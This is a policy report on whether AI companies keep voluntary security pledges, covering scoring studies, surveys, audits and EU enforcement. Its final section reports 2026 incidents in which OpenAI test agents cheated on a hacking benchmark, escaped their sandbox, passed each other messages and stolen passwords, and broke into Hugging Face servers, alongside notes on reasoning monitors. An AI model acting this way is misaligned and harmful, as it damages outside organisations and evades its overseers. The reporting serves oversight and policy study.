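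Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and agreed on 75.6% of them. They called this substantial agreement, which is a little generous because about half of the final answers were yes, so two people guessing in those proportions would have agreed about half the time. The whole team then discussed the 117 disagreements and settled on an answer for each. Much of the disagreement came from the pledge's vague wording, since companies promised things like "advancing privacy" without explaining what would count.

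The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped. The Forum publishes advice on meeting such commitments, and it gives its members a way to share information, which earned them points directly. But frontier developers probably had the most reason to do these things even without the Forum.

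Companies did best on watermarking and other ways to identify AI-generated content (92%). They did much worse on simulated attacks (35%) and on rewards for outsiders who report flaws (34%), and worst of all on weight security. The paper has two averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, a software company that, as far as the researchers knew, does not develop frontier models. The detailed scores give Palantir all three points by default, which makes 11 points out of a possible 48, or 22.9%. The introduction lists Palantir among the companies with no points, which leaves 8 out of 48, or 17%. The lower figure is the better one to quote, because it counts only points that a company earned with published evidence. (Leaving Palantir out altogether gives 18%.)

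Five companies earned those eight points:

| Company | Secure environment for weights | Insider threat programme | Access limited to staff who need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No evidence | No evidence |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No evidence |
| Google | No evidence | No evidence | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No evidence | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No evidence | Yes |

All 16 companies had promised an insider threat programme for the models in scope, and only Anthropic had published evidence of one.

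### What such a score can and cannot show

Anthropic and Salesforce may both have lost points while doing what they promised, because a company that said nothing about a practice got the same score as one that didn't follow it. Anthropic missed its third point because its policy described tools for managing access but didn't specifically mention access to model weights. Salesforce sells services that detect insider threats, but it got no point because it had not said whether it used them to protect its own AI systems.

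Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies also had a good reason not to publish details of their weight security, since these could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accepted this, but pointed out that at least one company had published evidence on each of the three questions. The others could presumably have published as much without putting their weights at risk.

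A company's silence is stronger evidence of inaction on rewards for reporting flaws than on other commitments, because a company has to publicize the rewards to attract reports. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, though some may have had schemes that were unclear about AI. Salesforce, for instance, rewarded people for finding security flaws but didn't specify that its AI systems were included.

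Some promises didn't fit the companies that made them. The promise to protect model weights was less relevant to Meta, which published the weights of its main models, and to several other signatories that mostly did not develop models. The researchers scored such cases inconsistently. Companies that made no audio or images got full marks for watermarking, but only Palantir got an automatic pass on weight security. Without the automatic points for watermarking, the average across all commitments would fall from 53% to about 50%.

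Another difficulty is that the pledge covered only some models. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 limited their promises to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Those that signed in September limited theirs to models more powerful than their own best at the time. The researchers scored each company's leading model at the end of 2024, so any of the first seven whose model was no better than GPT-4 could argue that its promises didn't cover that model.

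The study also doesn't show whether the pledge changed anything, because Wang and colleagues did not score what the companies were doing before they signed or compare them with companies that never signed. All 16 published information about what their models can do, but any company selling a product would do that without a pledge. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the researchers suspected that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better.

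A point doesn't prove good security either, because it is based on the company's own description. The safest conclusion is that most signatories gave the public no reason to believe they were protecting model weights as promised, though some surely were protecting them.

Wang and colleagues propose fixing this by changing how future pledges are worded. A pledge should specify what counts as keeping it, set different commitments for companies in different businesses, and require each company to report publicly on what it has done, perhaps after six months. They praised a web page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done on each. Other companies could easily copy this, although such a page gives only the company's own account.

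### What the Seoul signatories published

It is easier to see who kept the main promise made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which was to publish a safety framework. The law firm Freshfields sets out the terms in its summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Each company would explain in its framework how it measures the risks of its most advanced models and which risks it would consider intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that threshold. The details were due before a summit in France in early 2025.

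Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. Twelve of the 20 have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two published something narrower; IBM summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts IBM and Samsung as having failed too, which brings the total to eight. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, but also companies from several other countries.

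At least two of these companies still had no framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating by a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found none from Mistral or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

Even among the twelve, it is hard to tell how much the summit achieved. Anthropic had published its first framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so the pledge can't have been the reason. xAI weakened its plans after signing. Its draft framework set specific limits on what a model could do before xAI had to act. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those limits in tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report test results, although it had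 promised to share such results.

### What the frameworks say about security

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades the twelve documents against 65 criteria that reviewers at SaferAI, a non-profit, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria are very demanding for a young industry. Even a company that combined the best passage from every framework would score only 54%, but that is three times the median, and it would require only promises that AI companies have already made.

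The quality of the security measures varied widely. Amazon scored 74% and gave nearly three pages of detail, naming particular encryption standards. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40%, and Meta 10%. xAI and Naver scored zero. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

The reviewers also asked whether each company had stated how much security a model would need at each level of capability. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored highest at 90%. Google DeepMind, which tied its models to RAND's security levels, and Meta both scored 75%. OpenAI scored 10% because it did not say how much protection would be enough, although its framework includes a fair amount about its defences. Meta set clear aims but explained little about how it will meet them.

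Few companies offered any evidence that their defences would work. Amazon scored highest, at 50%, because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its defences. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial role for outsiders in checking whether their security was sufficient, and both scored 25% for it. Anthropic planned independent audits but did not make them mandatory. OpenAI required them for its second-highest level of risk but gave no detail for the highest.

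SaferAI's reviewers graded what companies wrote, so a company with excellent security and a short document would score badly. They also checked only whether a framework described a process, without judging whether the process was any good. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, so the framework's third place overall deserves some caution. The reviewers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check the result.

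The scores are also out of date for at least one company. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026 and later revised that to version 3.4.

### Promises that companies have rewritten

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous threshold. Some of the pledges now depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

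It is debatable whether a company that rewrites a pledge has broken it. The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model above their thresholds, but each chose its own thresholds and remained free to change them. A company can have good reasons for a change, for instance if a test turns out to measure the wrong thing, but anybody who relied on the original promise still loses it. The SaferAI reviewers complained that companies often revised their frameworks without explaining why, which makes it hard to tell whether a company was correcting a mistake or weakening its commitment.

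Companies have an argument for making a pause conditional. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that if a rival had already built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from Anthropic's own model "would be small", so it might lower its safeguards. This is reasonable for one company alone, but if every company has such a clause, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. The EU Code's exception for weight security is much narrower, because it applies only once a better model's weights are public.

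The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than pledges. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The panel graded six areas, and security was not one of them. The closest indicators were rewards for finding vulnerabilities and protection against people who retrain a model to remove its safeguards. A developer could therefore get a good grade while protecting its weights poorly, and Anthropic's C+ is not a rating of its security.

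The index also partly measures agreement with its publisher. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. These are two of 37 indicators. The finding about weaker pledges doesn't depend on them, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a framework.

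### Company reports under the G7 code

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The sixth of its eleven actions covers security, including the protection of model weights. Instead of signing the code, as they did the White House pledge, companies can answer a questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which publishes the answers.

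The OECD launched this system in February 2025. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that the first 19 responses appeared that April. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a total of 25 for the first round. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Fujitsu, NTT and Salesforce, as well as some research and educational institutions.

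The OECD (2025) concluded from the reports that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, for instance by attacking their own models to find weaknesses. This finding is compatible with a score of 17% on weight security. The OECD was summarising what companies chose to write about themselves, and a company can make real progress on testing its models while publishing nothing about who has access to the weights.

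The OECD did not check that the answers were true either. A place on its list is neither an endorsement nor a certificate, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, a notice from a civil society project on digital policy. The answers are also hard to compare. UDLAP, a Mexican university, found that most described risk management in general terms with few figures. Some organisations wrote about one model and others about the whole company, and some marked questions as "not applicable".

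Answering is optional and nobody has a list of companies that promised to answer, so nobody can calculate what share have failed to. But the questionnaire solves one problem Wang and colleagues had. It asks every organisation directly about information security, so a company that wants to say nothing has to leave a visible gap or write something evasive. The OECD invites organisations to update their reports each year, which should make it easier to notice when a company stops mentioning a safeguard. It launched a revised questionnaire on 2 June 2026 and asked for reports by 1 September for its next review (OECD, 2026).

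### What ordinary organisations do

British survey data gives some idea of how far businesses are from the practices in the UK Code. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the largest recent source, covered 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. About 31% of the businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices to manage the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. Charities gave similar answers.

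The 24% is a little unfair to businesses because it includes those only considering AI, which have no great need for such practices yet. But the figures are poor even if every business with AI security practices had already adopted AI tools. About 21% of all businesses had adopted them, and in that case only about 35% of these adopters would have security practices. It was also easy to answer yes, since a rule about which chatbot staff may use could count as a security practice.

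IFF Research's *Providing Government with Essential Data on Businesses' AI Safeguards* describes an earlier telephone survey for DSIT of 350 businesses, conducted in January and February 2024. Of those using AI, 47% had no security practices specifically for it. The two surveys' samples were very different, which may explain the apparent decline in the later one. IFF Research chose seven sectors where AI was likely to be common or where a security failure could harm the public, such as critical infrastructure. DSIT's later sample represents businesses in general, most of which are tiny. The 2024 figure is therefore more relevant to high-risk uses of AI, although it is almost three years old and predates the Code.

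Many businesses also lack the ordinary security on which the Code builds. The Code requires staff training, a plan for incidents and checks on suppliers. In the 2025 survey, businesses of all kinds, including those that don't use AI, reported the following:

| Practice | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security training or awareness sessions in the past year | 19% | 84% |
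| Formal incident response plan | 25% | 76% |
| Review of the risks from immediate suppliers | 15% | 48% |

Supplier checks are the weakest of the three, and they matter a great deal for AI because most organisations buy it from someone else. One medium-sized company told interviewers it had asked for a customer database with multi-factor login but knowingly bought one without it. A company that does this with ordinary software is unlikely to press an AI supplier about prompt injection.

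These answers come from the businesses themselves, and some may have exaggerated. The survey also can't show whether the Code has had any effect, because DSIT did not ask the AI question in earlier years. If DSIT repeats the question, it will have a simple test of how seriously to take businesses' plans, since 38% said they planned to introduce practices within a year.

### Where the studies agree and where they part

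The studies of leading developers all found a wide gap between the best and worst companies. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in all three sets of overall scores. The studies also all found that companies publish much more about testing their models than about protecting them, and that outsiders can rarely verify what companies publish.

They differ more on individual companies, particularly on security:

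| Company | Weight security, Wang and colleagues | Security measures, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 33% | 74% | Not rated |
| Anthropic | 67% | 40% | C+ |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 67% | 49% | Not rated |
| OpenAI | 67% | 40% | C |
| xAI | Did not sign | 0% | F |

Amazon's results depended heavily on the question asked. Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence of three particular practices and found it for one. SaferAI assessed how thoroughly Amazon's framework described its security, and Amazon, which runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, had many security measures to describe. Anthropic did worse in SaferAI's review because it explained its basic security in detail but gave only the intended results of its stricter standard. The differences in the first column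 are also smaller than they look, because there were only three questions and one more yes would have given Amazon the same score as Anthropic.

Differences in how the studies treated companies' silence probably explain most of the remaining disagreement. Wang and colleagues counted silence as failure, so their scores are likely to understate what companies do. The OECD heard only from organisations that wanted to report, so its findings are likely to be too flattering. The British survey reached businesses that would never have published anything, but it had to rely on their own accounts.

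None of these methods would detect a company that writes an excellent security policy and doesn't follow it. That would take an inspector with access to its systems, or a successful attack on them.

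## How adherence is checked and what a breach costs

Signing a voluntary code seldom gives anyone the right to inspect the company that signs. Most of these codes leave the checking to the company or to an auditor it chooses and pays. The main exception is the EU Code, because the law behind it lets a regulator demand documents and fine a company that breaks that law.

| Method | Who checks | What evidence they see | What failure costs |
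|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The company | Anything it chooses to look at | Usually nothing, unless the claim misled customers or investors |
| Published report | Anyone who reads it | What the company decides to publish | Criticism or a poor score |
| Conformity assessment | The company, a customer or an outside assessor | Documents and tests for each requirement | The right to claim conformity, and perhaps a contract |
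| Independent audit | An outside firm, usually paid by the company | Internal records, interviews and sometimes live systems | A critical report, which may stay confidential |
| Regulator's demand | In the EU, the AI Office | Documents and, if necessary, the model | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Self-declarations and published reports

A company's claim to follow the UK Code is a self-declaration. It may be honest, but nobody else has checked it.

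The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) worked in much the same way. In the version for the companies that joined that September, signatories "intend" their promises to last until regulations cover substantially the same issues. Congress has passed no such law, so the promises should still apply. But no outside body had the job of checking them, and a company that stopped keeping one would face no penalty under the pledge.

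Published reports are more useful because readers can compare them with a company's earlier reports and with those of its rivals, though not with what happens inside the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper proposing audits and a legal duty of care for AI developers, argues that the secrecy of AI development makes it difficult or impossible to tell whether self-reported safety measures work. Companies also face few consequences for failing. xAI got a zero from SaferAI for its security measures and an F from the Future of Life Institute, but neither organisation can do more than publish the grade.

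### Conformity assessment

ETSI planned a technical specification, TS 104 216, to set out how to assess an organisation against EN 304 223. Wired-Gov, a British service that republishes government news, described it as "currently in development" in January 2026, and it is unclear whether ETSI has published it since. Without the specification, a company can still hire an assessor, but two assessors may use different tests and reach different conclusions.

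ETSI's equivalent 2021 document for connected household devices illustrates how such an assessment could work. The manufacturer fills in a form stating which provisions its product meets and supplies technical details to support each answer. The assessor first checks whether the design would meet each provision, then tests whether the product behaves as described.

An assessor could check the water company's assistant in a similar way. For the provision on least privilege, the vendor would list the permissions the assistant needs, and the assessor would compare that list with the permissions its account actually has. If the assistant was supposed only to read records but could also change them, the assessor would find out, whereas the company's own risk assessment might never reveal it.

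The duty to give model weights "proportionate" protection would be much harder to assess, because EN 304 223 doesn't specify how much protection is enough. TS 104 216 could suggest some tests, but a document for checking compliance with a standard is an awkward place to add requirements.

The assessor doesn't have to be an outsider, so companies could run the same tests on themselves. That would still be better than an untested claim of compliance, because a customer could ask for the results. The AI Standards Hub, a British project that helps organisations use AI standards, expects EN 304 223 to make it easier to produce evidence for audits and supplier checks.

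Passing an assessment against ETSI's EN 304 223 would not prove compliance with the EU's AI Act, because EN 304 223 does not appear to be a harmonised standard. The European Commission can give that status only to standards it has requested, and it did not request any from ETSI under the Act. A company can show a regulator its assessment as evidence of careful work, but the regulator doesn't have to presume that the company complies.

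### Independent audits

An auditor can see things that a company would not publish. A common audit in the software industry is SOC 2, a scheme run by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In the more thorough version, the auditor checks whether a company's security controls worked over several months. If the company's rule is to close the accounts of departing staff within a day, the auditor picks some former employees and looks up when their accounts were closed. The company normally shows the full report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

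A SOC 2 audit is limited because the company describes its own controls and has some choice about which systems the audit covers. A clean report on the system that runs a chatbot may not cover the research computers that hold the next model's weights.

The Joint Commitment of September 2026 promises outside audits at six leading developers, with a similar weakness. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, which calls for four layers of control:

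- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer wants, in areas such as cyber security, biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

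The auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer plans to review one in every thousand of its model's test sessions for signs of hacking. The auditor can confirm that it does so, but the pledge doesn't require the auditor to assess whether that is enough.

None of the four layers mentions the theft of model weights. The first mentions cyber security, but this seems to mean the danger a model poses to other people's systems. A company could therefore pass its audit while protecting its weights badly.

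The board committee may also be less independent than it sounds. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so committee members would be overseeing someone who can replace them. They could still ask awkward questions and put the answers on record.

### What the Joint Commitment has achieved so far

The September text had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December 2026, after a meeting between the companies and a task force it calls the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

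These dates make the pledge much easier to check, because anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has an auditor. But nobody has set a deadline for finishing an audit, and the auditors may have little to examine at first, because the companies' minimum standards aren't due until a month after the auditors start.

There is still no formal penalty for missing a deadline. When the task force began work in October, it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The administration may be able to enforce that warning informally. It also has a separate framework for reviewing new models, which Conner calls a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). A developer that expects officials to review its next model has a reason to stay on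 good terms with them, whatever the pledge allows. But this pressure is unpredictable, and a company could also earn goodwill in ways unrelated to security.

Supporters see the pledge as a reasonable start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. Duball reports that Zuckerberg told reporters it was only a beginning. According to Mascellino, the companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They could use those meetings to add the missing detail themselves.

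Critics object that the companies control too much of the process. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The phrase "operating as intended" supports that objection. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

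The pledge also has no body to check the auditors. Desai (2026) raises this gap in *Schellman CEO* and has a commercial interest in doing so, because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, but the gap is real. In established certification schemes, an accreditation body checks that certifiers are competent and impartial. Without one, a developer could hire a firm that has never tested a frontier model, or one that depends on the developer for most of its income.

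Governments could do the assessments themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, considered this option in reviewing a proposed framework that relies on private assessors. It pointed out that a private assessment industry would have to start from scratch. With only about five frontier laboratories to cover, a government team could be faster and more independent. It would need expert staff, but so would private firms, and a government team wouldn't have to worry about losing a client.

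### What the EU Code changes in law

The EU Code is different because the AI Act gives it a specific legal role. Article 53 sets duties for all developers of general-purpose models. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, including adequate cyber security for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under both articles, a company may "rely on codes of practice" to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard.

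A company that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that the company could, for example, compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain how it covers any gaps. The guidelines also warn that such companies may get more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta has to justify all of its methods to the Commission, and xAI has to justify those on transparency and copyright.

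The Act grants a "presumption of conformity" to companies that meet a harmonised standard, and in a few other cases, but not to those that follow a code of practice. For a company that meets such a standard, the regulator has to start from the position that it complies with the duties the standard covers. Following the Code is good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can examine it and reach a different conclusion. Under the Code's own terms, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Commentators therefore overstate the benefit of signing when they describe it as a presumption of compliance, as Martino Lena (2026) does in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*.

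The difference between the Code and a harmonised standard could matter a great deal for weight security. Suppose a signatory sets a Security Goal that does not cover foreign intelligence services, and spies then steal its best model. The company could show that it followed its own plan and the measures in the Code, but the Commission could still decide that the goal was too low and the protection inadequate under Article 55. If the company had followed a harmonised standard that specified the necessary protection, it would have had a much stronger defence.

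Companies are fined under the Act for breaking the law, not for departing from the Code. A signatory that skips one of the Code's measures but protects its model equally well by other means has not necessarily broken the law, and a company that never signed can be fined for weak security. In setting a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the company made under a code. The maximum for a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion.

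### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its AI Office now has three main powers. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether a company complies, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It may appoint independent experts for this and ask for access to the model or its source code. Under Article 93 it can ask the company to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

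The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55, which covers cyber security and serious incidents. Each document was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, thought misleading. The Act allows fines for ignoring a request and for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. In earlier years, a company that wrote something evasive in a questionnaire or public framework risked only bad publicity.

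The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, and a tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool may be especially useful for security. A document request would probably not reveal that researchers keep model weights on their laptops in breach of company policy, but a colleague could report it.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It does not appear to have fined anyone in its first four months, but it is too soon to judge it, since a fair investigation takes longer. How much it can do will depend on its staff. The Institute for Security and Technology made the same point about American proposals for mandatory testing before release. If a developer may release its model once a deadline passes, the test means little unless the agency has enough people to finish in time. The Office has no such deadline,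 but it can still receive more paperwork than its experts can assess.

Martino Lena argues that the Office can see a company's results but may not notice the choices behind them. In capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. That choice was cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a safer-looking score for the same behaviour. Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements, and that each company explain what it chose and why.

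The idea would also suit security. Every signatory could be required to state, in the same format, which attackers it had excluded from its Security Goal and how likely it thought a successful theft to be. The AI Office could then see at once if one company was far more relaxed than the others, though it would still have to check whether the answers were true. Hungary has suggested the more direct method of placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

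### When a broken promise breaks the law

A pledge with no penalties of its own can still create legal liability, because companies may not mislead their customers or investors. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business may not falsely claim to have signed a code of conduct. It can also break the law by advertising that it is bound by a code and then ignoring a commitment in it, but only if the commitment is "firm" and "capable of being verified" and the breach is likely to affect an average consumer's decision.

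These conditions exclude much of what AI companies have promised. A commitment to keep a register of every device that holds model weights is firm, and an inspector could verify it. A promise of "proportionate" protection is probably too vague. Also, few people probably choose a chatbot because of how its developer guards the weights. Business customers, such as the water company, can't use the directive, so they would need to put the promise in their contracts.

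In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims. In 2020 it acted against Zoom, which had advertised end-to-end encryption for its video calls though it held keys that could have let it access them. Zoom paid no fine, but it had to set up a security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years. The FTC could bring a similar case against an AI company that lied about its security, but it may not be eager to. Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

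Securities law offers the closest precedent. In an attack discovered in December 2020, Russian state hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds and used its updates to reach its customers. SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website claiming that it followed a NIST framework, enforced strong passwords and limited access to its systems. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds in 2023, alleging that the company's staff knew much of the statement was untrue.

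In July 2024, a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds but allowed the fraud claim over the Security Statement to continue. The judge dismissed the claims about blog posts and press releases because their general praise of the company's security was too vague for investors to rely on. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent. SolarWinds had settled a separate shareholder suit for $26 million in 2022.

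The case suggests that a specific claim to follow a security framework can support a fraud suit, while a general promise to be "safe by design" probably can't. It also gives lawyers a reason to keep pledges vague and to advise some clients not to sign, since a company that says nothing about its security faces little risk under this branch of the law.

No court seems to have held an AI developer liable for breaking a voluntary security code. The class action against OpenAI over one of the 2026 incidents relies on a law against unauthorised access to computers rather than a broken promise. But developers risk more when they sell shares to the public. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of harm from security exploits. If a listed company told investors that it had met the Joint Commitment's deadline for hiring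 an auditor when it had not, those investors would have a much clearer complaint than the pledge itself provides.

### Checking security without revealing it

A diagram showing where the model weights are stored, which staff can reach them and which alarms protect them should stay secret. But companies could safely publish more than they sometimes imply. A developer could state which kinds of attacker it expects to stop, which firm last tested its defences and when, and how many serious problems remain open. An attacker would learn little from this, except perhaps from the number of open problems, which the company could withhold until it has fixed them.

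Checks that can't be done in public require an inspector who can see confidential material. Under the EU Code, companies send detailed reports to the AI Office, and the AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The public therefore has to trust the Office. The Office also becomes a target for spies, since it will hold descriptions of how several leading laboratories defend themselves. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reading the most sensitive documents at the company and taking away only their own conclusions.

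An auditor can do the same under a confidentiality agreement and publish a short opinion. Simulated attacks are well suited to this. A company could hire a team to try to steal a dummy file from where it stores its model weights, then publish whether the team succeeded and how long it took, but not how it got in. This would be far more informative than a description of the defences, provided the company chose a competent team and let it use its best methods.

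It is harder to justify keeping rules secret than keeping defences secret. The Trump administration has not published its framework for reviewing models. As Conner points out, this leaves open which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether developers may share their models with other governments. Knowing which models need a review would not help a thief, but without that information outsiders can't tell whether a company has avoided a review or never needed one.

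Cryptography can help with some narrower problems. A company could publish a hash of its confidential security plan on the day it adopts it. If the weights were stolen a year later, an investigator could hash the plan the company handed over and compare the result with the published hash to see whether anyone had changed the plan. Some chips can also produce a signed statement of the software they are running, so an outsider could check that the program guarding the weights is the version an auditor approved. Neither method would detect a forgotten copy of the weights on an old server, so somebody would still have to search for one.

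## What the security incidents of 2026 showed

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported that models had attacked real targets during one of its own tests. All four companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments, and the incidents happened during the kind of testing they had pledged to do. Most voluntary codes focus on protecting AI systems from attackers and offer little advice on containing the models themselves. This gap explains much of what went wrong, but OpenAI also failed to act on several warnings.

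### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line.) OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, in a sandbox without internet access. It had left off the safeguards that stop its products from helping with attacks because it wanted to measure the agents' full ability.

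OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many of the agents tried to cheat. They found previously unknown flaws in a service that let them install software, got onto the internet through it, and went to Hugging Face to look for the answers. Agents that were supposed to work separately also left each other messages and shared stolen passwords. One agent noted that attacking a real company was "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to take part.

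According to the technical report that OpenAI published the same day, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at another company's service and broke into a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. But Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the agents had also attacked OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

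An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. A promise to test models before release doesn't clearly apply to such a model, although it could evidently do harm without being released.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed that some agents had got onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

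A second alert came on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the software service. This time staff found that an intruder had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, closed the known gaps and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But they resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders responsible for handling the alert had not understood that the agents were communicating with each other, though one of the company's teams had noticed this in May.

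OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its shorter post says "should have", which fits the facts better.

OpenAI also had tools that might have prevented the break-in. It used automated monitors to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The monitors it had in July might not have done as well, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the incident. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

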